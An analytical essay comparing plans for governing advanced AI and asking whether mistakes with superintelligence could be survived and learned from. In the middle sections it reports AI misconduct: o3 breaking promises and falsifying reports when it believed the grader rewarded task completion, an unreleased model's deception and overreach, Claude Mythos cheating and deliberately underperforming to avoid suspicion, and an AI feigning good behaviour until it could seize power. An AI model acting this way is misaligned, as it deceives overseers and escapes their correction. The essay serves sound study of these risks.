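MIRI has published a proposal for such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It describes a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe uses of AI. The restrictions would last until development could continue without risks such as human extinction, war or misuse by malicious actors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the terms are this strict because catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone anywhere builds a superhuman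 AI with present methods.

The full proposal is more than fifty pages long, but it is an example of an agreement, not a finished text. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is also an example. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and expect governments to spread the provisions over several treaties.

Critics of the MIRI proposal complain that it has no exit plan. A contributor to *New report*, an online discussion of the proposal, replied that the treaty would create an international body with the power to change the rules, and that Plan A hardly has more of an exit plan. The reply is partly fair, because Plan A's pause also has no fixed end if alignment stays unsolved, but Plan A does say what governments should do with the time and roughly when they might finish.

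### Sabotage, a short delay or a race

The scenario includes three other courses that a US president might take in 2029:

- **Plan B:** the US sabotages China's AI programme to widen its own lead, then spends the time it gains on safety.
- **Plan C:** the leading American company gives up part of its lead to work on safety for a few months.
- **Plan D:** companies race through the automation of AI research at nearly full speed, with a small share of their resources, at least 1%, going to safety.

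According to Hamamoto, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B, 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than the other three. He gave no comparable figure for Plan S.

The five authors who estimated what will happen all consider Plan D the most likely, at 25% to 50%, and give Plan A 3% to 15%. They still think a detailed proposal is worth having as a standard for judging what politicians suggest.

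### Preventing a few catastrophes and nothing else

A planner could also attempt far less, with governments naming a few catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, and controlling only the steps that lead to them. They would not set a date for superintelligence, a general limit on capability or a final state for the world. This minimal position is more a common attitude than a published plan. Krier comes close to it with his exceptions for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

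In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building their ability to act later. They argue that some policies would reduce the risks from AI without slowing innovation much, so a government could adopt these without first deciding how dangerous AI will become.

Vitalik Buterin has suggested a way to add to the minimal position as evidence comes in. People who disagree about AI would agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or devastating new pandemics. If enough of these appeared within a set period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown or pause. Both sides could accept this today, since each expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have rushed past many supposed red lines before.

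How minimal the position is depends on which catastrophes it aims to prevent. To prevent an engineered pandemic, governments might control access to dangerous biological materials and leave AI companies mostly alone. To also prevent a superintelligence from escaping human control, they may need to track chips and inspect data centres, much as they would under Plan A or Plan S. The minimal position would then differ from Plan S mainly in taking no view on what should happen afterwards.

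### How much each plan demands of its regulators

The plans differ in how much they decide in advance and in what people would have to find out later. Plan D requires little of regulators, but only because it leaves the hard judgements to companies, which would have to know whether they still controlled their own systems.

| | Fixed in advance | Left open | What regulators would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
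| **Plan A** | Chip tracking, inspections, public research, a shared ceiling, limits on robots, a pause at the level of top experts and an eventual handover | How fast the ceiling rises, how researchers solve alignment, how long the pause lasts and what values AI systems have | Where nearly all AI chips are and what they are doing, how capable each model is, whether the next one is safe and when people can trust AI with power |
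| **Plan S, including the MIRI treaty** | A halt to more capable AI, chip tracking and restrictions on training and research | When and how development resumes | Where the chips are, whether anyone is training a large model, which research is dangerous and, later, when it is safe to resume |
| **Plan B** | Sabotage of China's programme and safety work during the time gained | How far the US escalates and how long the delay lasts | How advanced China's programme is, how China will retaliate and how much safety work is enough |
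| **Plan C** | A short delay by the leading company | How long it waits and what it does with the time | How large its lead is and whether a few months of work have made its AI safe |
| **Plan D** | Almost nothing beyond a small share of resources for safety | Nearly everything, including how companies control their AI | Very little, because companies make the decisions |
| **Minimal position** | A short list of catastrophes and controls on the steps that lead to them | Everything else, including whether anyone builds superintelligence | How each catastrophe could happen, who could cause it and which controls would stop them |

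## Can mistakes with advanced AI be survived and learned from?

The planners justify demanding so much of regulators mainly by arguing that trial and error, which has worked tolerably well for most technologies, could fail for superintelligence. They agree that people learn from mistakes, but doubt that people would get the chance to learn from a mistake with such a system.

Learning by trial and error depends on three conditions:

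1. People survive their errors.
2. They find out what went wrong in time to change course.
3. The trials they can run safely resemble the dangerous case.

Lindblom's officials usually have all three. If Congress gets a pension reform wrong, the country carries on, pensioners complain, and the next reform is much like the last one.

When a mistake can't be survived, learning from safe trials can to some extent make up for that. An airliner crash may kill everyone on board, but engineers learn a great deal from wind tunnels and test rigs, so they don't have to learn everything from crashes. Even a danger that nobody could survive would be manageable if small, safe trials taught the right lessons. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether weaker AI systems show how stronger ones will behave.

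### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide can be local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. On this scale even the Second World War was endurable, though Bostrom added that an endurable disaster can still be horrible. People have lived through many wars, epidemics and industrial accidents and changed their habits afterwards, but he argued that with an existential risk there is "no opportunity to learn from errors".

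His first example of an existential risk that people created is the first atomic explosion, in 1945. Some of those involved worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but physicists had to work this out by calculation, because nobody would have survived to learn from a failure. So people can learn about a one-shot risk without taking it if they have a good enough theory. AI researchers have no theory of that quality about how a superintelligence would behave.

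In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development into the time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and the time after. Before that point, engineers can test a system, watch it fail and correct it. After it, their methods have to work the first time, on a system unlike any they have practised on. They compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but conditions in space are somewhat different, and nobody can repair it by hand after launch.

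In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen is more concerned with timing. He thinks fixing problems as they arise has usually worked. For every case like asbestos or leaded petrol, he counts thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He expects this approach to work for AI too in the short term. But it depends on AI improving slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and experts can be badly wrong about what is coming. For example, Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

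Nielsen fears that even an obedient AI could help someone find a cheap way to kill most of humanity. This is a difficulty for decentralists who want many independent experimenters, because a mistake by any one of them could be fatal for everyone.

### The arithmetic of repeated trials

Suppose that each release of a markedly more capable AI carries a 5% chance of ruin. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. The chance of getting through one release is 0.95, and the chance of getting through 20 is:

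0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

A risk that may sound tolerable if taken once leaves people with only slightly better than a one-in-three chance of avoiding ruin after 20 releases. By the fourteenth release, ruin is already more likely than not.

The calculation assumes that people learn nothing from one release to the next. If each release taught them enough to halve the danger of the next, the risks would run 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and the chance of surviving all 20 would be about 90%. The calculation also assumes that each release carries a separate risk. The 5% might instead be the chance that the whole approach is unsound, and a sound approach might never fail. People would then face the risk only once and have a 95% chance of surviving, however many systems they released.

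Decentralists can therefore accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion. But they need a source of learning, and survival alone provides little evidence of safety. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that each release carries a 5% risk of disaster and that none carries any. After 20 releases without disaster, they should still put the chance of the 5% risk at about 26%. To halve the danger each time, people need near misses and faults that are bad enough to notice but small enough to survive.

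The same arithmetic applies to Plan A, under which governments raise the limit on AI step by step, because each step is a trial. More study between steps should lower the risk, but Kokotajlo still estimates a 15% chance of catastrophe under the plan. Plan S does best on this count because only secret projects could run the dangerous trial while the halt lasts.

### Laws that take two years

How long people have to react depends on how fast AI improves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Public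 models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Suppose a legislature sees a worrying test result and takes two years to pass a law. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would double about 6.7 times in those two years, growing roughly 100-fold. If the best models could do 27-hour tasks when the lawmakers started, they could do 2,700-hour tasks by the time the law passed, which is more than a year of full-time work for a person. The lawmakers would have drawn their evidence from much weaker systems.

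METR's estimate of the doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts and uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so growth over two years might be anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

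Real governments can be slower than the imaginary legislature. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that the EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties had been due to take effect in August 2026. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about 22-fold during that 16-month postponement.

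International rules on autonomous weapons have taken even longer. Governments agreed to start developing them in November 2026, at a UN conference in Geneva, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts now have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not yet decided whether it will be binding. METR's trend should not be extended over 13 years, because its doubling time would then multiply the time horizon by about 11 trillion.

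The comparison is a little unfair to governments. A law that makes companies report serious incidents does not go out of date each time models improve, and a regulator with general powers can act without waiting for a new statute. Companies can also respond to their own tests within days. But slow legislation is still a problem for decentralists such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on public bodies to fund defences and spread warnings.

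### Fast on tests, slower at work

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked as a paid consultant for the AI Futures Project, thinks its members expect too sudden a jump in AI's power. He expects that people shown today's AI test scores 10 or 20 years ago would have predicted a dramatically transformed world, perhaps with AI systems holding great political power or most office jobs under threat. Yet when Plan A appeared in July 2026, he judged AI's effects underwhelming compared with its measured abilities, apart from the revenue of AI companies.

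Ngo is unsure why, but he offers three possible explanations. Models may rely on memory more than people do, so good results on familiar tasks exaggerate how well they would handle unfamiliar ones. A few slow steps in putting AI to work may delay everything else. The third explanation, which he favours, concerns cooperation. He argues that psychology has attracted many brilliant people, but their work over recent decades hasn't added up to steady progress, and large numbers of clever AI systems might disappoint in the same way. He expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, until control over AI matters about as much in 10 to 20 years as control over the US or Chinese military does today. That would be very fast by historical standards, but it would leave years to notice mistakes.

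Figures from inside AI companies give him some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that models manage in real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam found that the real task length at OpenAI was roughly 12 minutes, and that it grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The growth rate matters more here than the level because the hundredfold calculation depends on it. Naam answers several objections to the comparison, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

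METR's update points to one reason for the difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward works best where a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for much of ordinary work.

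The planners answer that the effect to watch is AI speeding up AI research, which happens inside companies and does not need the rest of the economy to change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. All the forecasters on the project now think that, unless people deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff.

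In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project's members also say they tend to expect a smooth acceleration over months or years rather than a sudden leap, though they disagree among themselves about the details. An earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, points out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Smooth growth gives people warnings, but it doesn't guarantee enough time between a warning and the danger.

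The same reply cites an argument about COVID-19 from early March 2020. One group extrapolated the rising case numbers and expected a pandemic. Another thought the world rarely changes so fast and wanted more evidence. The second attitude is often sensible, but when a danger grows fast, evidence that would convince everyone may arrive too late to help.

Ngo's gap could ease this problem or make it worse. It gives people time only while the obstacle holding AI back remains. The public learns what AI can do mostly from its effects, so if the effects lag behind the abilities, the warnings do too. If the obstacle then disappeared, people might have to deal with several years of improvement at once.

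Even specialists struggle to interpret signs of AI progress as they appear. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. METR's statistical range for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

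### When good behaviour depends on the grader

Quick feedback does little good if it comes from tests that don't show how a model will behave after release. Developers test a model before releasing it and hope it will behave equally well afterwards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated one reason it might not.

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which it has learned.

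Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated a grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leaders by changing what a model believed about each. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers could have put the preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might have recognised that as a test.

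Researchers tested two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, one from early and one from late in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
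|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second experiment, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, on four saved versions of o3 and 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more. When the researchers gave the model conflicting demands from users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later versions had not just become more obedient to anything they read.

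The 9% is worrying for anyone who hopes to learn from tests, because a developer who tested the late version while it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have found it fairly trustworthy. The same version broke its promise nearly ten times as often when it believed the grader rewarded something else. The researchers suspect that punishing such a model for dishonesty might mainly teach it what graders look for, though this experiment did not test that.

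The evidence is limited. It comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the versions tested lacked the safety training that o3 received before its release to customers. The model broke a promise about a file editor, which is far less serious than trying to seize power.

Decentralists can also claim the study as a success in learning from a safe trial, since the researchers found a bad tendency in a system that could do little harm, measured it and watched it grow. But they needed an elaborate method to see it, and they are unsure the method will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone had planted a belief and hide their real preferences. In one example they chose for illustration, a newer model, GPT-5.5, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

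### What a pause at GPT-2 would have cost

Krier's example of GPT-2 shows the same difficulty more clearly. He and the planners agree that stopping at GPT-2 would have been a mistake, which is why, under Plan A, no one pauses until companies have built roughly the most capable AI that people can still control.

Researchers would have missed a lot if they had only had GPT-2 to study. GPT-2 continued whatever text people gave it. It did not carry out long tasks for a grader and could hardly have had a useful representation of one. Researchers could have studied it for a decade without seeing the behaviour that Højmark and colleagues found in o3. Krier is right that some problems exist only in capable systems and can't be studied by reasoning about AI in the abstract.

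But this also worries the planners. If people could not learn from GPT-2 what would go wrong with o3, they may not be able to learn from today's models what would go wrong with a superintelligence. The decentralists' answer has to be that people built many models between GPT-2 and o3, each fairly similar to the last, and could learn from every one. That is reasonable as long as the steps stay small and people have time to study each of them. The planners think that people would have "a few months at most" for the last and most important steps under the alternatives to Plan A, compared with ten extra years under Plan A.

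Plan A also has a difficulty here. To stop at the most capable AI that people can control, regulators must recognise that level before they pass it, and like everyone else, they would have to judge it from weaker systems.

### Failures that people caught early

The best recent example for decentralists is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released to the public. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

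In this case trial and error worked. The company found the fault before it could harm any customer, and it shelved an imminent release without a government order, despite strong commercial reasons to go ahead. But outsiders cannot learn from the episode how many faults such tests miss. The tests caught a model that misbehaved during testing, whereas the planners most fear one that behaves well until testing is over. Shelving a release also protects only the public, and the planners expect the most dangerous systems to work inside AI companies first.

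Other warnings have come from incidents small enough to survive. Højmark and colleagues mention an Anthropic report that its Claude Mythos model obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Because someone checked, researchers now know that a model can do this.

Bostrom gives a more frightening example from biology. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus did not affect people, but it showed what someone might do with smallpox. Sometimes scientists recognise a danger without an accident. Nielsen notes that researchers who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might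 fail to recognise, publicly gave up the work after concluding that it could cause mass extinctions.

A warning helps only if people act on it. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The AI Futures Project points out that Grok's owners took it down briefly and then brought it back, and that millions of people went on using it to check facts. The failure was very visible but did little lasting damage. If most failures are like that, people may conclude that AI failures don't matter much.

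### Signs that danger starts small

One kind of failure might never come in a small size. An AI that wanted power and understood its situation would have good reason to behave until it was likely to succeed, because people would notice a feeble attempt and correct it. Several observations would still make it more believable that dangerous failures appear first in forms that people can survive:

- When researchers find a serious fault in a new model, they can go back and find milder forms of it in earlier ones. Højmark and colleagues found something like this in o3. A fault that went from undetectable to severe between one version and the next would be evidence on the other side.
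- People who have studied only the current model write down what will go wrong with the next one, and how often, and then turn out to be right.
- The most capable models behave the same whatever they believe about the grader. In the late version of o3, that belief changed the rate of broken promises by 78 percentage points. Decentralists should hope to see the difference fall towards zero, and to see records of real use match the test results.
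- A correction that works on one model keeps working on its successors, including in situations that the developers never trained for.
- Companies and governments finish dealing with one serious incident before much more capable models arrive. At METR's current rate, a response that takes three months arrives before the time horizon has doubled.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still object that every observation comes from before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. No amount of such evidence can fully answer that objection. The objection also counts against Plan A, whose regulators would rely on the same kind of evidence when they decided around 2040 that AI systems were trustworthy enough to take power.

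## Do evolved institutions work against threats without precedent?

Decentralists can draw on experience beyond tests of weaker AI systems. Courts, contracts, elected legislatures and scientific societies have survived centuries of wars, frauds and new technologies, and people have corrected many of their faults. Decentralists can argue that institutions tested for this long will probably cope with superintelligence better than anything a committee designs for the purpose.

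Hayek set out the theory behind this argument in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He argued that nobody designed the moral and legal rules that let huge numbers of strangers cooperate. People often disliked these rules and could seldom explain what they were for. But the groups that happened to follow them grew richer and more numerous than their neighbours, and the rules spread as those groups did. The fatal conceit is the belief that reason can improve on these rules.

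In 1945 Hayek wrote about knowledge scattered among living people. He later made the bolder claim that a rule may work without anyone alive knowing why. A planner who abolishes a rule because they can't find a good reason for it may be discarding the results of many forgotten trials.

Hayek never quite settled whether rules spread because neighbours chose to adopt them or because conquerors imposed them. A rule's survival also doesn't prove its merit. The essay *The Evolution of the Market* agrees with Hayek that moral rules do not come from reason, but objects that success at replicating is not an adequate reason to leave something alone.

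### What has to be true for old rules to be wise

Suppose several hundred villages in a dry region each have their own rule for sharing river water. Over a few centuries, a good rule could become the common one without anybody understanding it, if five conditions hold. The villages must start with different rules. There must be enough villages and enough dry years that a good rule does not lose out through bad luck. Villages with bad rules must fail or switch to a neighbour's rule. Children must learn the rule accurately enough that people still follow it a century later. And the rivers must keep behaving much as before, since a new dam upstream could make the best rule useless.

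Researchers call this process cultural group selection. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives two requirements for it: groups must have different traits, and some of those traits must spread more than others. Traits can spread because groups copy them or because the groups that have them outlast the others. A gang of lobster fishers can see the radio antennas on a neighbouring gang's boats and copy them. It can't see a rival's good bookkeeping, but that practice may still spread if gangs without it keep failing.

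### How quickly a copied rule goes out of date

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled an environment that keeps changing. He built on ideas from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution with mathematical models. His imaginary animal, the snerdwump, has to choose between two behaviours, each suited to one of the environment's two possible states. Its fitness, meaning its success at surviving and reproducing, is w + b if its behaviour suits the current state and w − b if it does not.

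In each generation there is a probability u that something disturbs the environment, after which both states are equally likely. Some snerdwumps investigate the environment for themselves. They always find the right behaviour, but the effort costs them a share c of the benefit, so their fitness is w + b(1 − c). Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which in the simplest version costs nothing. The animal they copy may itself have copied, so the answer may be many generations old. The chance that nothing has disturbed the environment in n generations is:

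(1 − u)^n

After a disturbance, the old answer is no better than a guess, so an answer n generations old has an expected advantage of b(1 − u)^n, which shrinks quickly unless change is rare. The table shows the chance that nothing has changed since someone last checked, assuming a human generation is 25 years.

| Chance of change per generation | Rule 1 generation old | Rule 10 generations old (250 years) | Rule 40 generations old (1,000 years) |
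|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Copying also becomes less useful as more animals do it. If a share p of them copy, the average advantage of copying is:

b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

When copiers are rare, nearly all of them copy an animal that checked the environment a generation ago. But copied answers eventually become worthless if every animal copies, because none of them checks the environment. Natural selection settles at the point where copying and investigating are equally beneficial on balance. If investigating uses up half the benefit of a right answer, 11% of the animals will investigate when the environment has a 10% chance of changing each generation, 43% will when the chance is 30%, and all of them will when it is 50%, so copying dies out.

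At that balance, the population is on average no better off than if nobody had copied. This is awkward for Hayek, who treated the spread of a rule as a sign that it helped the group. The result doesn't refute him, because selection in this model acts on individuals and he was writing about competing groups. Rogers concluded only that nobody can take the benefits of culture for granted, and he acknowledged that human culture might have useful features that his snerdwumps lacked.

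The model also partly supports decentralists. If investigating uses up 90% of the benefit, more than half of the animals will copy even when the chance of change is 80% per generation. Following a rule that is probably out of date can still be the best choice when finding a better one is hard enough, so a planner can't dismiss an institution merely because it is old. But copying helps only because somebody once worked out an answer to the problem, and nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence and learned which rules work.

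### How slowly groups replace one another

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographers' records of clans in New Guinea, where warfare was common, to test whether competition between groups was strong enough to spread useful customs. Turchin writes in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that they found between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7%. Typically, a clan disappeared when it lost a war to its neighbours and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same study for a rate of 10%.

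As a rough illustration of these rates, suppose that one clan in ten has a better way of settling disputes, and that clans with this custom never disappear and always replace those that do. At the median rate, nine clans in ten would have the custom after about 300 years. It would take about 520 years at 10% per generation, about 150 at the highest rate and about 3,400 at the lowest.

These assumptions make the process look more reliable than it is, since a clan with excellent customs can still lose a war because its neighbours outnumber it. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) acknowledge that the New Guinea records also contain little information about which customs helped clans win. They prefer an example from southern Sudan, where the Nuer's customary marriage payments helped hold together larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka. The Nuer could therefore raise larger forces,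 and they expanded rapidly into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

Larger groups replace one another even more slowly. Turchin points out that New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which could hardly have survived if whole peoples had wiped each other out as often as clans did. Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years, which is less than half a generation. Waiting for societies with bad AI policies to disappear would take far too long under any of the plans.

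### One planet and no earlier trial

Planners also object that a global threat leaves no alternatives for selection to act on. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) make this argument about climate change and other environmental damage in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*. They think that throughout human history, groups that extracted more from their surroundings tended to grow and displace others. Rules to limit the damage came later and worked best inside a single society. For example, countries fine polluters within their own borders much more heavily than anyone fines them across borders.

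Good rules for managing a planet could evolve in the same way only if many societies competed, each with a planet of its own, but humanity has "only one patch". Competition between smaller groups on Earth also favours whatever helps one group against another. Fierce rivalry between gangs of Maine lobster fishers seems to have increased cooperation within each gang, but not between gangs. In the University of Maine's *Evolution might stop humans from solving climate change, says new study*, Waring warns that cultural evolution among such groups will tend to solve the wrong problems.

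The number of trials also differs between kinds of group. Waring and colleagues count about 200 nations, which last roughly 250 years, and an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. On those figures, at least 15 million companies end every year, but on average fewer than one nation does. Companies should therefore adapt much faster than governments. But a nation has some reason to look after its own territory, whereas selection among companies favors those that acquire resources, even if doing so causes damage elsewhere or later.

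The argument applies fairly easily to AI. Customers and investors will quickly find out which of the many AI companies build capable systems. But no earlier civilisation tested rules for controlling a superintelligence and passed them on. *Evolution of the polycrisis* illustrates this kind of danger with seabirds that eat plastic because they can't tell it from plankton. Their way of choosing food served them well until there was plastic in the sea.

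Waring and colleagues do not claim that failure is certain. They admit that models of how sustainable institutions evolve leave out foresight, so people may solve shared problems more readily than the models predict. They also list existing global agreements, including the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The countries that made that treaty had no other planet's experience to learn from either. Decentralists can cite it as proof that ordinary diplomacy coped with an unprecedented global threat. Planners can reply that the diplomats coped by designing worldwide controls before the worst damage occurred. Both are right, though ozone loss was slow enough that scientists could measure it while there was still time to act.

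### The urn of inventions

Bostrom thinks institutions have survived every technology so far mostly by luck. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they can't put one back once they have drawn it. If the urn contains one, institutions will have survived every technology drawn before it, so their record doesn't show that they could survive a black ball.

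Bostrom illustrates this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction while walking in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but he could have persuaded them only by explaining the danger, which would have spread the idea. A government that banned nuclear physics would have had to defend the ban in court and in public without giving its reasons. Students removed from their courses would have tried to guess the secret, and some would have succeeded.

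The example is strong because the institutions in it are good. Scientists make progress by publishing, and courts protect people by making governments explain themselves, but both practices would have helped to spread the bomb.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than 50% in global output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. The default condition, which roughly describes the present world, has three features:

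- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from secretly preparing an illegal act.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He thinks people can do little about the third feature, so protection against most black balls would mean changing the first two. For the first, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and software watching for signs that someone is preparing an attack. For the second, he wants global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous disputes between states.

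Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build such institutions after the danger becomes obvious. Governments have to explain why an agreement is needed, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions to carry it out, and by the time the last country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. During the Cold War all sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

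Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. People also know more beforehand than the urn metaphor implies. Bostrom suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, since researchers can often tell which lines of work are dangerous. Superintelligence would not be a complete surprise, because people have been arguing about its dangers for years. Existing institutions have therefore had some warning, though they may not have used it well.

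### Faster ways to learn

Competition between groups is only one way cultures change, and probably the slowest. Richerson and colleagues emphasise that people choose whom to copy, whether the successful, the prestigious or the majority, and that they also invent things deliberately. Useful changes can therefore spread without any group collapsing. These researchers think culture first developed as a way of coping with the rapid climate swings of the ice ages. But they describe the institutions of complex societies, built up over the past 10,000 years, as a relatively slow accumulation of workarounds.

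Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared the speed of cultural and biological change, using 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as arrowheads, clay pipes and houses, and 503 in the bodies of animals. He adjusted for the length of time over which each rate was measured, because reversals cancel out over longer periods and make change look slower. Over one year, the typical change was about 2.2% for artefacts and 1.4% for animals. Over 1,000 years, it was about 42% for artefacts and 6% for animals.

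Culture does change faster than bodies do, but the size of a pot can change without anyone learning anything. No one in this debate proposes to wait for genes to solve the problem, and institutions have to keep pace with AI, which is much harder than changing faster than genes. Some crafts also hardly change at all, and Perreault notes that Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

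The decentralists' best reply is that people inherit ways of finding new answers as well as particular answers. A particular answer, such as a tax rate or a building code, can go out of date as (1 − u)^n describes. Science, courts and markets are ways of finding new answers. A scientist who inherits the habit of testing claims by experiment is like the snerdwump that investigates for itself, and that habit can be centuries old and still produce up-to-date results. A judge can likewise apply an old principle of negligence to a machine that nobody had imagined when earlier judges developed the principle.

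This reply defeats the crude version of the planners' argument, in which institutions fail simply because they adapted to something else. A narrower worry remains that general methods also depend on conditions that may not hold, though they go out of date less often than particular answers. A court needs someone who has suffered harm to bring a case, and an insurer needs survivors to pay, so both depend on errors that people can survive. Scientists correct one another by publishing, but publishing Szilard's imaginary discovery would have been disastrous.

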